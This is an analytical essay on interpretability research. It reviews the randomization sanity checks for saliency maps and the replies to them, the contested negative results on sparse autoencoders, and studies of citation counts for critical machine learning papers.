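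Their first test randomized the network's weights, which hold everything it learned in training. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. In the cascading version, they randomized the layers cumulatively from the output back to the input, making a new map at each stage. They also randomized one layer at a time while leaving the others unchanged.

The other test retrains the network on shuffled labels. A photo of a junco might now carry the label "corn", so the network can only memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained such networks to over 95% accuracy on the training images, though accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. They then compared these networks' maps with those from networks trained on the true labels. In their example, the test would catch an explanation of CT scan diagnoses that stays the same when the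 diagnoses are assigned at random.

The tests used several measures of similarity between two maps. Spearman rank correlation orders the pixels in each map by importance and compares the orderings. It was computed both with and without the signs of the values. Dropping the signs makes strong evidence against a class count the same as strong evidence for it. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the maps patch by patch, and another measure compares their edges. The networks included Inception v3, trained on the photo collection ImageNet, and smaller ones trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing.

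### Which methods passed

| Method | Map after randomizing the weights | Verdict of Adebayo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | Changes | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | Pass |
| Guided backpropagation | Stays almost the same | Fail |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Stays almost the same | Fail |
| Integrated gradients | Signs change, but the outline stays visible | Mixed |
| Gradient × input | Signs change, but the outline stays visible | Mixed |

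The mixed results for integrated gradients depend on the measure. When the attribution values kept their signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. With absolute values it stayed high, and a person could still make out the bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. This happens because the formula multiplies the gradient by the input. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied the same image by two unrelated random vectors and found that the products still resembled each other.

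Grad-CAM passed despite one unfavorable result. On Inception v3, its maps stayed among the most similar to the originals by SSIM, about level with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, perhaps because Grad-CAM maps are so smooth. It passed on the other evidence, including the test with shuffled labels, which made its maps more disconnected.

Guided backpropagation also failed less completely on shuffled labels than on random weights. Shuffling the labels visibly changed its maps, but they still gave positive importance to most of the digit, and an analyst could easily have mistaken them for real explanations.

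Adebayo and colleagues used a very small network to explain why untrained networks can produce outlines. The network slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU and sums the results. The gradient at any pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. This pattern is constant across a uniform area, so the map is flat there, but the pattern changes at an edge. This happens even with a random filter. They suggest that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and they call their paper a step toward better evaluation rather than a verdict on existing methods.

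### Replies to the tests

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of the three inventors of integrated gradients, wrote the earliest reply, *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. They objected to a workshop version of the critique, before the final paper came out. About 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and with a black baseline, integrated gradients gives each of them exactly zero, whatever the network. Two maps that share so many zeros will have a high rank correlation even if the rest is random. In a simulation with random positive numbers, setting the same half of the positions to zero in both maps was enough to push the correlation above 0.8.

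After Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4. They calculated that even multiplying the image by random numbers would give a correlation of 0.424. When they kept the signs and all the pixels, the correlation fell to zero. They said they had not shown that the method was trustworthy, only that this evidence didn't show it was untrustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues said that their final paper addressed these concerns, and it does report the correlation with and without signs. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) cite the final paper but say that it tested unsigned maps, and they repeat the objection as if nobody had answered it. Even specialists writing about a critique can miss part of the exchange that followed.

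Yona and Greenfeld raised a different objection in defence of guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a good map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for an untrained network might do the same. The two maps would then look alike even if the method worked properly. The same thing could happen with ImageNet photos, which often have one centred object.

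To get around this, they designed tasks where the right answer isn't the whole object. In one, half of the MNIST digits were missing their lower part, and the network had to identify which ones. In another, they put two small ImageNet pictures side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the one from a particular group. The trained network's guided backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the maps from an untrained network and from one not trained on this task highlighted both pictures. Plain gradients showed the same pattern, so this test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

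This disproves the broadest reading of the critique, that guided backpropagation never depends on the model. It is less reassuring for someone who uses the method on ordinary images, because Yona and Greenfeld judged their maps by eye and built the tasks so that trained and untrained networks would differ. A scan with one organ in the middle is probably more like an MNIST digit than like an image of an espresso beside a baboon, so the user would still get a plausible map from a network that had learned nothing.

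Binder and colleagues criticized the randomization test itself. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another method that tends to score poorly on it. They ran a different test on 1,000 ImageNet images, blurring the patches that each map rated highest and measuring how far the network's confidence fell. A good map should give its highest ratings to the patches whose blurring lowers confidence most. LRP and guided backpropagation did better on this test than plain gradients and integrated gradients.

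They offer two explanations for the conflict. One is that the randomization test gives noisy maps good scores. Two maps of pure static have almost no similarity, so a method that outputs static would score very well while explaining nothing. Plain gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of why they did so well.

The other explanation is that randomizing the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the whole network won't either, whatever the random layers do, so an accurate map should stay dark there. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for the chance that a group of weak signals outweighs a group of strong ones after randomization. The chance is about 3% for two groups of equal size when one is ten times as strong as the other. Some networks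 also have skip connections that carry signals around a layer, so randomizing that layer may barely change the output.

Binder and colleagues still accept that changing a model's weights should affect its explanations. They conclude that the test can detect whether randomization has any effect on a map, but shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass. They also admit that their preferred test is imperfect because blurring patches creates unnatural images.

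I don't think the blurring result vindicates guided backpropagation, because outlining the main object in an image is usually a good way to find what an ImageNet network uses.

 

An outline can therefore score well without revealing anything about the network. It would help least when the network relies on the background, the kind of fault a saliency map is supposed to expose.

Researchers have mostly kept using the test since then, but they expect less of it. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of methods for evaluating explanations, includes it as a standard metric and describes a 2024 version by Hedström and colleagues, which averages the results over noisy copies of the input to make them more stable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be useless in practice. It also credits Adebayo and colleagues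 with showing that deconvolution, a forerunner of guided backpropagation, fails. But Adebayo and colleagues didn't include deconvolution in their main experiments, and they attribute a similar finding to a theoretical paper by Nie and colleagues.

### Which citations count

None of these replies refutes the narrower claim that a convincing guided backpropagation map of an ordinary image is no evidence of what the network has learned, because an untrained network may give nearly the same map. The tests therefore refute the original claim that such a map, by itself, explains a trained model's decision. A citation relies on that refuted claim only if the citing paper uses guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM to find out what a model learned.

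This excludes most citations of work on saliency maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the tests, and a paper that compares a new method with guided backpropagation isn't necessarily relying on guided backpropagation. Integrated gradients falls in between, because the objection applies to judging unsigned maps by eye and much less to using the signed numbers.

Some of the papers also cover more than one method or topic. The 2016 version of *Grad-CAM* introduces both Grad-CAM, which passed, and Guided Grad-CAM, which failed, so a citation could refer to either. Guided backpropagation comes from "Striving for Simplicity: The All Convolutional Net" (Springenberg et al., 2014), which people may cite only for its network design.

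Treating all saliency methods as refuted would be as wrong as ignoring the critique, because some methods passed the tests. Grad-CAM was one of them, so citing Adebayo and colleagues as proof that it ignores the model reverses their result.

### The available counts

No published source seems to give citation counts for the critique and every method from one database on one date, so there is no proper citation ratio for this case. The available figures give some idea of how large the error from combining sources could be. A table in *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for the Grad-CAM paper by Selvaraju and colleagues, while an undated web listing gives 20,561. Other undated listings, which don't name their databases, give 7,396 for the integrated gradients paper by Sundararajan and colleagues and 2,324 for the critique by Adebayo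 and colleagues. There is no comparable figure for guided backpropagation, the method for which a count would matter most.

Grad-CAM has about 13 or about 9 times as many citations as the critique, depending on which Grad-CAM figure one uses. Grad-CAM passed the critique's tests, so either ratio is little evidence that researchers ignore refutations.

The critique is also heavily cited. It was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Paper Digest's *Certificate of Recognition* (2026) ranks it the tenth most influential paper from NeurIPS 2018, based on citations in research papers and patents. If authors still overlook it, the main reason can't be that it is little known.

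Critical papers in machine learning are cited more than average, and the high count for "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" fits that pattern. But it probably also has a more specific cause. Adebayo and colleagues gave researchers a test to run on their own methods, and others later ran similar random-baseline tests on sparse autoencoders. Many people probably cite the paper because they used the test. Their citations show that they know about the critique, but not whether users of guided backpropagation do.

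### Recent papers

The small check found five papers from 2025 and 2026 that use or describe guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM, which is too few for a percentage. It also didn't establish whether any of them cites the critique, so there is no co-citation share to report, only a classification of how the papers treat the methods.

One of them clearly relies on a method that failed the tests. In *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals*, Ragonesi, Fresca and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 8,842 simulated heart recordings to locate an extra electrical pathway in the heart. They used Guided Grad-CAM to find out which of the 12 recording leads mattered most to the network, partly to make it more transparent to doctors. The method identified lead V2, in agreement with an earlier simulation study.

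That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the earlier study found that the signal itself varies most in V2. A map that followed the shape of the signal instead of the network's reasoning might also highlight V2. A randomization test could help show which one the map follows. The network's accuracy, above 95%, doesn't depend on the answer.

The other four are harder to fault. *A Systematic Study of Deep Learning Models and xAI Methods* (2025), on MRI scans, calls Guided Grad-CAM the most visually precise method, the kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned against. It still uses Grad-CAM for the final analysis, because Guided Grad-CAM was awkward to build into existing networks. *A Novel CustNetGC Boosted Model with Spectral Features for Parkinson's Disease Prediction* (2025) repeats the claim that Guided Grad-CAM shows what distinguishes one class from another, but it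 too uses Grad-CAM.

*Soft-CAM* (2025) describes guided backpropagation as one of the methods it compares with its own, and *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There* (2026) covers it in a review of earlier medical work. Both mentions count as background.

The count should exclude medical papers that use only Grad-CAM and its relatives, such as *Towards Optimal Convolutional Transfer Learning Architectures for Breast Lesion Classification* (2025). *Bridging visual saliency and large language models for explainable deep learning* (2026) also compares its maps with the actual outlines of brain tumours. This comparison can show whether a map highlights the tumour, but it can't show by itself that the network used the tumour to decide.

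Some researchers who develop new methods have changed their practice. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) cites the warning about edge detectors and applies Adebayo and colleagues' procedure to its own maps. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomizes its network from the top down, and *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomizes its network in three different orders. All three report that their maps change as they should. These papers were found by searching for the test itself, so they can't show how many developers run it.

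*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested its maps because they look like the output of an edge detector. It randomized all the weights and made new maps for 100 ImageNet images. The average correlation between old and new maps was 0.278, and the highlighted regions had an overlap score of only 0.042, where 1 would mean identical regions. The maps evidently depend on more than the edges in the picture.

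*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports a failure of one of its own methods, a result that developers may be less inclined to publish. Randomizing the last three layers left the maps from that method, SplitLRP, almost unchanged, with a rank correlation of about 1.00. The paper cites the known shortcomings of top-down randomization and uses the test only as a complementary check, much as Binder and colleagues recommend. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) instead turns the change in the map into a continuous score, which is riskier because noise alone can raise such a score.

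Some medical research has also used the test. *LAYER* (2025), on the tissue layers involved in low back pain, randomized its network and found that the average size of its saliency scores fell significantly. It took this as confirmation that the scores reflect what the network learned. But Adebayo and colleagues set out to test the pattern of the scores, and that pattern could stay the same across the tissue even if all the scores shrank.

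## Sparse autoencoders and the contested negative results

A language model's activations are long lists of numbers that mean little to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) converts each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero. Researchers hope that each nonzero entry stands for something people can name, such as legal language or words beginning with W. Interest in the method grew quickly after 2023, but in early 2025 several groups reported that simpler tools did better on practical tasks. The dispute is unresolved, partly because the two sides often argue about different claims.

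### Splitting activations into features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a network one neuron at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from a possible explanation called superposition. A layer whose activations are lists of 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. A model that needs more features than that could use directions that overlap a little, and these would seldom interfere as long as few were active at once.

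An SAE tries to recover those directions. It is a small neural network that researchers train on a language model's activations while leaving the language model unchanged. Given an activation vector x, its encoder computes one coefficient for each feature:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

Each row of the matrix M is the direction of one feature, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its coefficient and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training looks for the M and b that make the following loss as small as possible:

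loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant α times the sum of the coefficients.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Three times the first direction plus four times the second gives exactly (3, 4), and so does five times the third. Both reconstructions have zero error, but their coefficients add up to 7 and 5 respectively. With α = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the reconstruction that uses a single direction.

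The penalty also shrinks the coefficients that remain. In this example, the loss is lowest when the third coefficient is 4.95 instead of 5. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes newer designs that control sparsity in other ways. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of coefficients for each input and set the rest to zero, while JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold that a coefficient has to exceed to be kept.

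### Three claims about the features

The main claim of Cunningham and colleagues, stated in their paper's title, is that sparse autoencoder (SAE) features are interpretable. They tested this by having a language model read text on which a feature was active and describe what the feature responds to. The model then used its description to predict the feature's activation on other text, and the feature's score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. SAE features scored higher on average than single neurons, random directions and two standard mathematical decompositions, but this advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last. The first five features in one early layer scored between −0.11 and 0.57, so some were not interpretable at all by this measure.

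*Towards Monosemanticity*, by Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, reported interpretable features in a small model the same year. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), by Templeton and colleagues, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model.

A more ambitious claim is that the features are the units the model uses. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a dictionary in which every true feature of the network has a close counterpart. They tested their features on sentences like "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" instead of "Bob", copied some of the feature values into the original run, and measured how close the output came to that of the Vanessa version. Getting equally close took fewer changes with SAE features than with principal components. This is evidence that the features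 affect the output, but it doesn't show that they are the units the model uses.

Some researchers hoped to go further and "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", a goal that Paulo and Belrose (2025) quote in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A complete list might let people check that a model will never lie, which explains much of the interest from alignment researchers.

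The remaining claim is that SAEs help with practical tasks. In 2023 this was mostly a hope. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that their method might be a foundation for later work to make models more transparent and steerable. A failure on a practical task is evidence against that hope, but it doesn't contradict any result in their paper.

### Tests with random networks and random features

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, borrowed their approach from the randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A larger language model described 100 features from each SAE. Given new text with some words marked, it then predicted from the description alone whether those words would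 activate the feature.

On the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced every input word with fresh noise, so overly generous scoring alone doesn't explain the overlap.

An untrained network can still have features that are easy to describe. A word always enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers may preserve enough of this pattern for an SAE to find a feature that responds to a single word, such as "serendipitous". Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few words, while features from trained models responded to a wider range of words in later layers. The interpretability score does not measure this difference.

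The result refutes the inference that a high score shows the SAE has found something the model learned. It doesn't refute the claim that SAE features are interpretable, since "responds to this word" is a good description. Bricken and colleagues had compared a trained and a random model in 2023 and found that their scores differed. But their model had only one layer, and Heap and colleagues found that the gap narrowed as models grew.

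In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized parts of the SAE rather than the language model. Their SAEs turned activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B into 73,728 features, with an average of 80 to 320 active at a time. One version fixed the decoder's directions at random values, and another fixed the encoder's. A third, "soft-frozen" version let the decoder's directions change during training but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or more.

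The closest matches to ordinary SAEs came mostly from the soft-frozen version, which scored 0.88 for interpretability against 0.90 for a fully trained SAE. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it sounds, because a soft-frozen feature could still point quite strongly towards something real. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned part 0.6 times as long as the whole vector. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activation space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

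The strictly random versions did worse on most tests. Freezing the decoder reduced the share of variance the SAE could reconstruct, from 0.85 to 0.58. It also reduced the score for editing facts from about 0.73 to about 0.6. An example of such an edit is moving Paris to Japan without changing the language people speak there. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

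The random decoder did score as well as the other version on one test, which uses a single feature to detect a concept such as the sentiment of a text. Both reached 0.70, probably because some of the tens of thousands of features will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a critique of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

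### Whether the features are the model's own units

If SAEs find the model's real features, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched each feature in one SAE to a feature in another, maximizing overall similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a similarity of at least 0.7 to those of its match. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features were shared. For smaller SAEs on a small Pythia model, 42% were shared, and even with nine training runs, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE appeared in no other run.

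Some of the features that appeared in only one run also had good descriptions, which refutes the idea that any one of these SAEs gives a complete list of a model's features. The finding leaves open whether the features in any one SAE are real, because two SAEs can find different features and both be accurate.

It also applies less clearly to the SAEs of 2023, because the figures of 30% and 42% come from the newer TopK design. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained with the older sparsity penalty, which Cunningham and colleagues used, were more stable. They mention earlier studies of GPT-2 in which SAEs shared more than 90% of their features, though those SAEs were smaller, which also increases overlap.

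Korznikov and colleagues tested the claim more directly on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They also gave the SAEs the correct number of features and the correct sparsity, which nobody knows for a real model. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but another design, BatchTopK, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 while explaining about 67% of the variance. When some directions were much rarer than others, as they probably are in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. Nearly all the recovered directions were common ones.

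These results show that an SAE can reconstruct well without finding the right features. They are weaker evidence about how many features an SAE misses in a real model, because the outcome depends heavily on the set-up. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another artificial test in which TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it could use 50 features at a time instead of 20.

TopK did best in the artificial test even though it was relatively unstable on real models. Perhaps this is because the artificial data consists of separate directions, while a real model's activations may have no single correct division into features.

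### Practical tasks

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on the model's activations. They collected 113 datasets, with tasks such as recognising front-page headlines, and worked mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average values differed most between positive and negative examples, and trained a simple classifier on them.

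The researchers asked whether having SAE probes as an option would help a user who tries several methods, keeps whichever does best on validation data, and then measures that one on separate test data. If they had instead compared dozens of SAE probes with a few ordinary ones and reported the best, some SAE probe would have won by luck. With plenty of data, the user would pick an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks and do slightly worse on average. SAE probes also brought no average gain when examples were scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. In separate head-to-head tests, SAE probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression when some labels were wrong or the test examples differed from the training examples.

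After publishing a more favourable post about SAE probes, Kantamneni and Engels wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline. They said this was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!"

Another much-discussed critique, also a forum post, is *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. They didn't consider its findings a good fit for a paper. They trained probes to recognise users with harmful intent, then tested them on new datasets and new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe on about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on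 the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

They also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstructions, and it too did worse than one trained on the original activations. This suggests that the SAE loses information the task needs. The team lowered the priority of basic SAE research for the time being, but said explicitly that they don't think SAEs are useless. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this post and the probing paper, so the two publications aren't fully independent. But both researchers had helped develop SAEs, so it is hard to attribute the results to hostility toward the method.

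The third test was of control. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tried to make two Gemma models include specific concepts in their answers, using 500 concepts for each of four layers. With an SAE, this means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it included the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. A zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

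| Method | Steering (0 to 2) | Detecting the concept (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |

The table suggests that detection scores were low mainly because the wrong features were chosen. When the researchers picked features using labelled examples instead of the published descriptions, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, about the same as the 0.914 scored by a classifier that uses only word counts and no information from inside the model. But better selection did not improve steering. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are often shallow and that this accounts for at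 least part of the SAEs' poor performance.

### The replies and the state of the dispute

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They report that SAE features came close to LoRA on the benchmark when selected and labelled with their own supervised procedure. If so, SAEs can score higher on steering than the low figure in the table. But even a tie with LoRA would leave SAEs behind prompting in the original results, and the procedure needs supervision, which SAEs were supposed to make less necessary.

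In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) concede that SAEs may be worse at acting on known concepts but argue that they are good at discovering unknown ones. Someone who wants to detect harmful intent already has the concept in mind, so they can label examples and train a probe. That approach doesn't work for finding which unexpected property of patients' records predicts an illness, because the researcher doesn't yet know what to label. Peng and colleagues argue that the negative results come from the first kind of task and the positive ones from the second.

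This is the best defence of the method, and nothing in the steering results contradicts it. It has some support from the critics too. The DeepMind team used SAEs to discover that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as ending in brackets. They fixed this before comparing the probes, since it might have misled the linear probe. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried using SAEs to find spurious correlations and bad labels, and simpler methods gave similar results. A fair test of the defence would compare SAEs with other ways of generating hypotheses.

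The instability that Paulo and Belrose found also makes feature discovery less useful as a safety tool. An auditor who finds a suspicious feature in a model has a lead to follow up, but learns much less from finding none, since another training run of the autoencoder might have turned one up.

By October 2026, Lamsiyah and colleagues were advising people who know what they want to detect to start with a supervised probe, and people who want to control a model to try simple activation directions before using an SAE. On one benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, a simple direction scored 84.5 and an SAE-based one scored 42.3, though the two used different layers. They find SAEs more compelling for exploration, or when researchers want one set of features for many questions.

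The critiques have refuted some strong claims, including that a single SAE can list all of a model's features and that a high automated score proves a feature was learned. They haven't refuted the claim that many features are interpretable. The practical value of SAEs depends on the task.

### Counting citations in an open dispute

No one has published citation counts for these original papers and critiques from one database on one date, so this case has no citation ratio either. Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper in September 2023, about sixteen months before the earliest critique above. The critique by Korznikov and colleagues dates from February 2026, so a same-period comparison with it could cover only about eight months so far.

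A database that leaves out web articles and forum posts would miss citations to both originals and critiques. The originals by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues are web articles, and the DeepMind critique is a forum post. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, cite all three originals and all five of the earlier critiques discussed above, a ratio of originals to critiques of 0.6. The database would count only one of those originals and four of the critiques, a ratio of 0.25, which makes the critiques look relatively more cited. Comparing only Cunningham and colleagues with the DeepMind post would give the opposite impression, because the database would record no citations to the post.

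Some of these works also appear under more than one first author or title, so a search by either could miss many citations. The conference version of the paper by Cunningham and colleagues lists Robert Huben first, so some authors cite it as "Huben et al." The DeepMind post's byline begins with Lewis Smith, but the listing for its audio version begins with Neel Nanda. Heap and colleagues first called their paper "Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers", and Korznikov and colleagues still cite it by that title.

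Besides affecting the search, the change of title shifts the emphasis from SAEs to the metrics people use to judge them. Peng and colleagues also changed their title, dropping the second half of "Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts". Anyone coding citation contexts in an ongoing dispute has to decide which version a citing author had read.

The set of critiques is also changing. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two papers reporting that SAEs had failed to help on a practical task. A year later, Korznikov and colleagues cited ten works on the method's limitations, a broader category than practical failures. A paper from early 2025 may therefore mention no critiques because few existed. Jørgensen and Hansen have since replied to AxBench, so a paper that now cites AxBench as proof that SAEs can't steer models also omits part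 of the dispute.

AxBench is also a benchmark, so its citation count, like that of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", will include papers that cite it only because they used its test.

### How recent papers cite the dispute

The small check found four papers from 2026 that cite at least one of the originals and aren't critiques themselves, too few for a percentage. The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues is the clearest case of a qualified citation. It cites Cunningham, Bricken and Templeton for the method's development, and Kantamneni, Heap and Korznikov where it discusses what the evidence supports.

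Two other papers also cite a critique. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) cites both Cunningham and Kantamneni, along with work on a known flaw in SAE features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites Templeton, Paulo and Belrose's finding that different training runs produce different features, and the defence by Peng and colleagues. That finding is more relevant to a paper about atomic features than a result about steering. Neither reference list shows whether the paper treats the original claim as standing, qualified or background.

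*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) cites all three originals, but the check didn't establish whether it cites a critique.

A fifth paper, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026), contains an example of an uncritical statement, though the check didn't confirm that the paper cites an original. Its background section introduces SAEs, without qualification, as a scalable way to break activations into "sparse, interpretable latent features". This is fair on a narrow reading, because many features are interpretable. But a reader could also take it to mean that the features reveal what the model has learned, an inference that Heap and colleagues undermined.

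All five papers are mainly about SAEs, so the check doesn't cover researchers who use SAEs as one tool among many to study something else.

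## Citation counts of critical papers across machine learning

No single database has supplied citation counts for both sides of any of the three alignment disputes. For machine learning as a whole, there is one large count. In *Did AI get more negative recently?*, Beese, Altunbaş and colleagues (2022) found that papers critical of earlier work receive more citations than the average paper of the same year.

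### Counting citations of critical papers

A few computer science students and one faculty member scored the titles and abstracts of 1,550 papers on a scale from −1 to +1. Papers score close to −1 if their main message is that existing datasets, evaluations or techniques are basically flawed, and close to +1 if they build on earlier work and report better results. Surveys usually score around 0. A typical negative paper showed that the language model BERT's score on a test of argument comprehension, within three points of untrained humans, was due entirely to statistical quirks in the test.

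Beese and colleagues then trained SciBERT, a language model built for scientific text, to predict these scores. They ran it on over 41,000 papers published between 1984 and 2021 at twelve venues for machine learning and natural language processing (the study of how computers handle human language). Fewer than 4% of the papers received negative scores. They took the citation counts from Semantic Scholar.

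To compare papers of different ages, Beese and colleagues measured how many standard deviations each paper's citation count was from the average for its year. Critical papers, those scoring −0.3 or lower, were cited more than average (p = 0.03 on a t-test, which compares two averages), and very negative papers were cited even more. Very positive papers, with scores above 0.8, were also cited slightly more than average. The paper shows the size of the advantage only as a curve on a graph, so it gives no exact figure for how many extra citations a critical paper can expect.

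I wouldn't put much weight on the p-value of 0.03. The cut-off for a "negative" paper changes between tests (−0.3 for citations overall, −0.5 for machine learning alone, −0.6 for acceptance at conferences), and a p-value means less when researchers could have drawn the line in several places. In machine learning alone, the result for negative papers had a p-value of 0.06. A few very popular papers can also raise the average of a small group.

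Beese and colleagues suggest that critical papers draw attention, perhaps away from the work they criticize. They cite Catalini and colleagues, who found that papers tend to lose citations after others cite them negatively. Beese and colleagues also considered whether critical papers are cited more because well-known researchers, who would get the citations anyway, write more of them. To check this, they compared researchers' h-indices. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. Researchers who wrote very negative papers had lower h-indices than the others, the opposite of what we would expect if this explanation were right. However, the comparison included only 69 very negative papers, against about 24,100 very positive ones, and it used h-indices from late 2021 instead of from when the papers came out.

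The selection of critiques is a bigger problem for measuring citation asymmetry. Beese and colleagues left out workshop papers, and their twelve venues don't include Distill, blogs or forums, so the critical papers in their data are mostly those that passed peer review at a large conference. They also scored each paper's attitude to earlier work in general, so a paper that criticizes a whole field's evaluation habits counts as negative even though it has no single target whose citations we could compare with its own.

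### Above the average and far below the target

Even if the result is right, critiques could still be cited far less than the papers they dispute. As an invented example, suppose the average paper of some year has 60 citations, with a standard deviation of 150. A critique from that year has 200 citations, and the paper it disputes, published the same year, has 2,000. The critique is about 0.9 standard deviations above the average and would count as a success in the data of Beese and colleagues. But the disputed paper is about 13 standard deviations above the average and has 10 times as many citations as the critique.

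This is expected, because critics tend to pick highly cited papers. If the same critique had disputed an average paper, the ratio would have been 0.3. A high ratio may therefore reflect the critic's choice of target more than how readers received the critique.

If both citation counts cover the period after the critique appeared, we can use them to calculate an upper limit on the share of papers citing the target that also cite the critique, without opening any of the papers. In the example, the critique has 200 citations and the target has 2,000, so at most 10% of the papers that cite the target also cite the critique. This limit holds however well cited the critique is compared with the average paper.

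### Whether reproducible papers get more citations

Failed attempts to reproduce a paper are another kind of bad news about it. In *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?*, Raff (2022) found some evidence that unreproducible machine learning papers get fewer citations, as we might hope. He used his own earlier attempts to reproduce papers, many of which he had picked out of personal interest. He doesn't state how many papers the analysis covered, but mentions nearly 100 that he had failed to reproduce.

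Raff took yearly citation counts from Semantic Scholar and modelled each paper's citation rate for up to ten years. The reproducible papers had higher rates and were more likely to be what he calls a "runaway success", with a citation rate that keeps multiplying. Like Beese and colleagues, Raff shows the estimate only on a graph, with 95% credible intervals. The model explained roughly 31% of the variation in citations.

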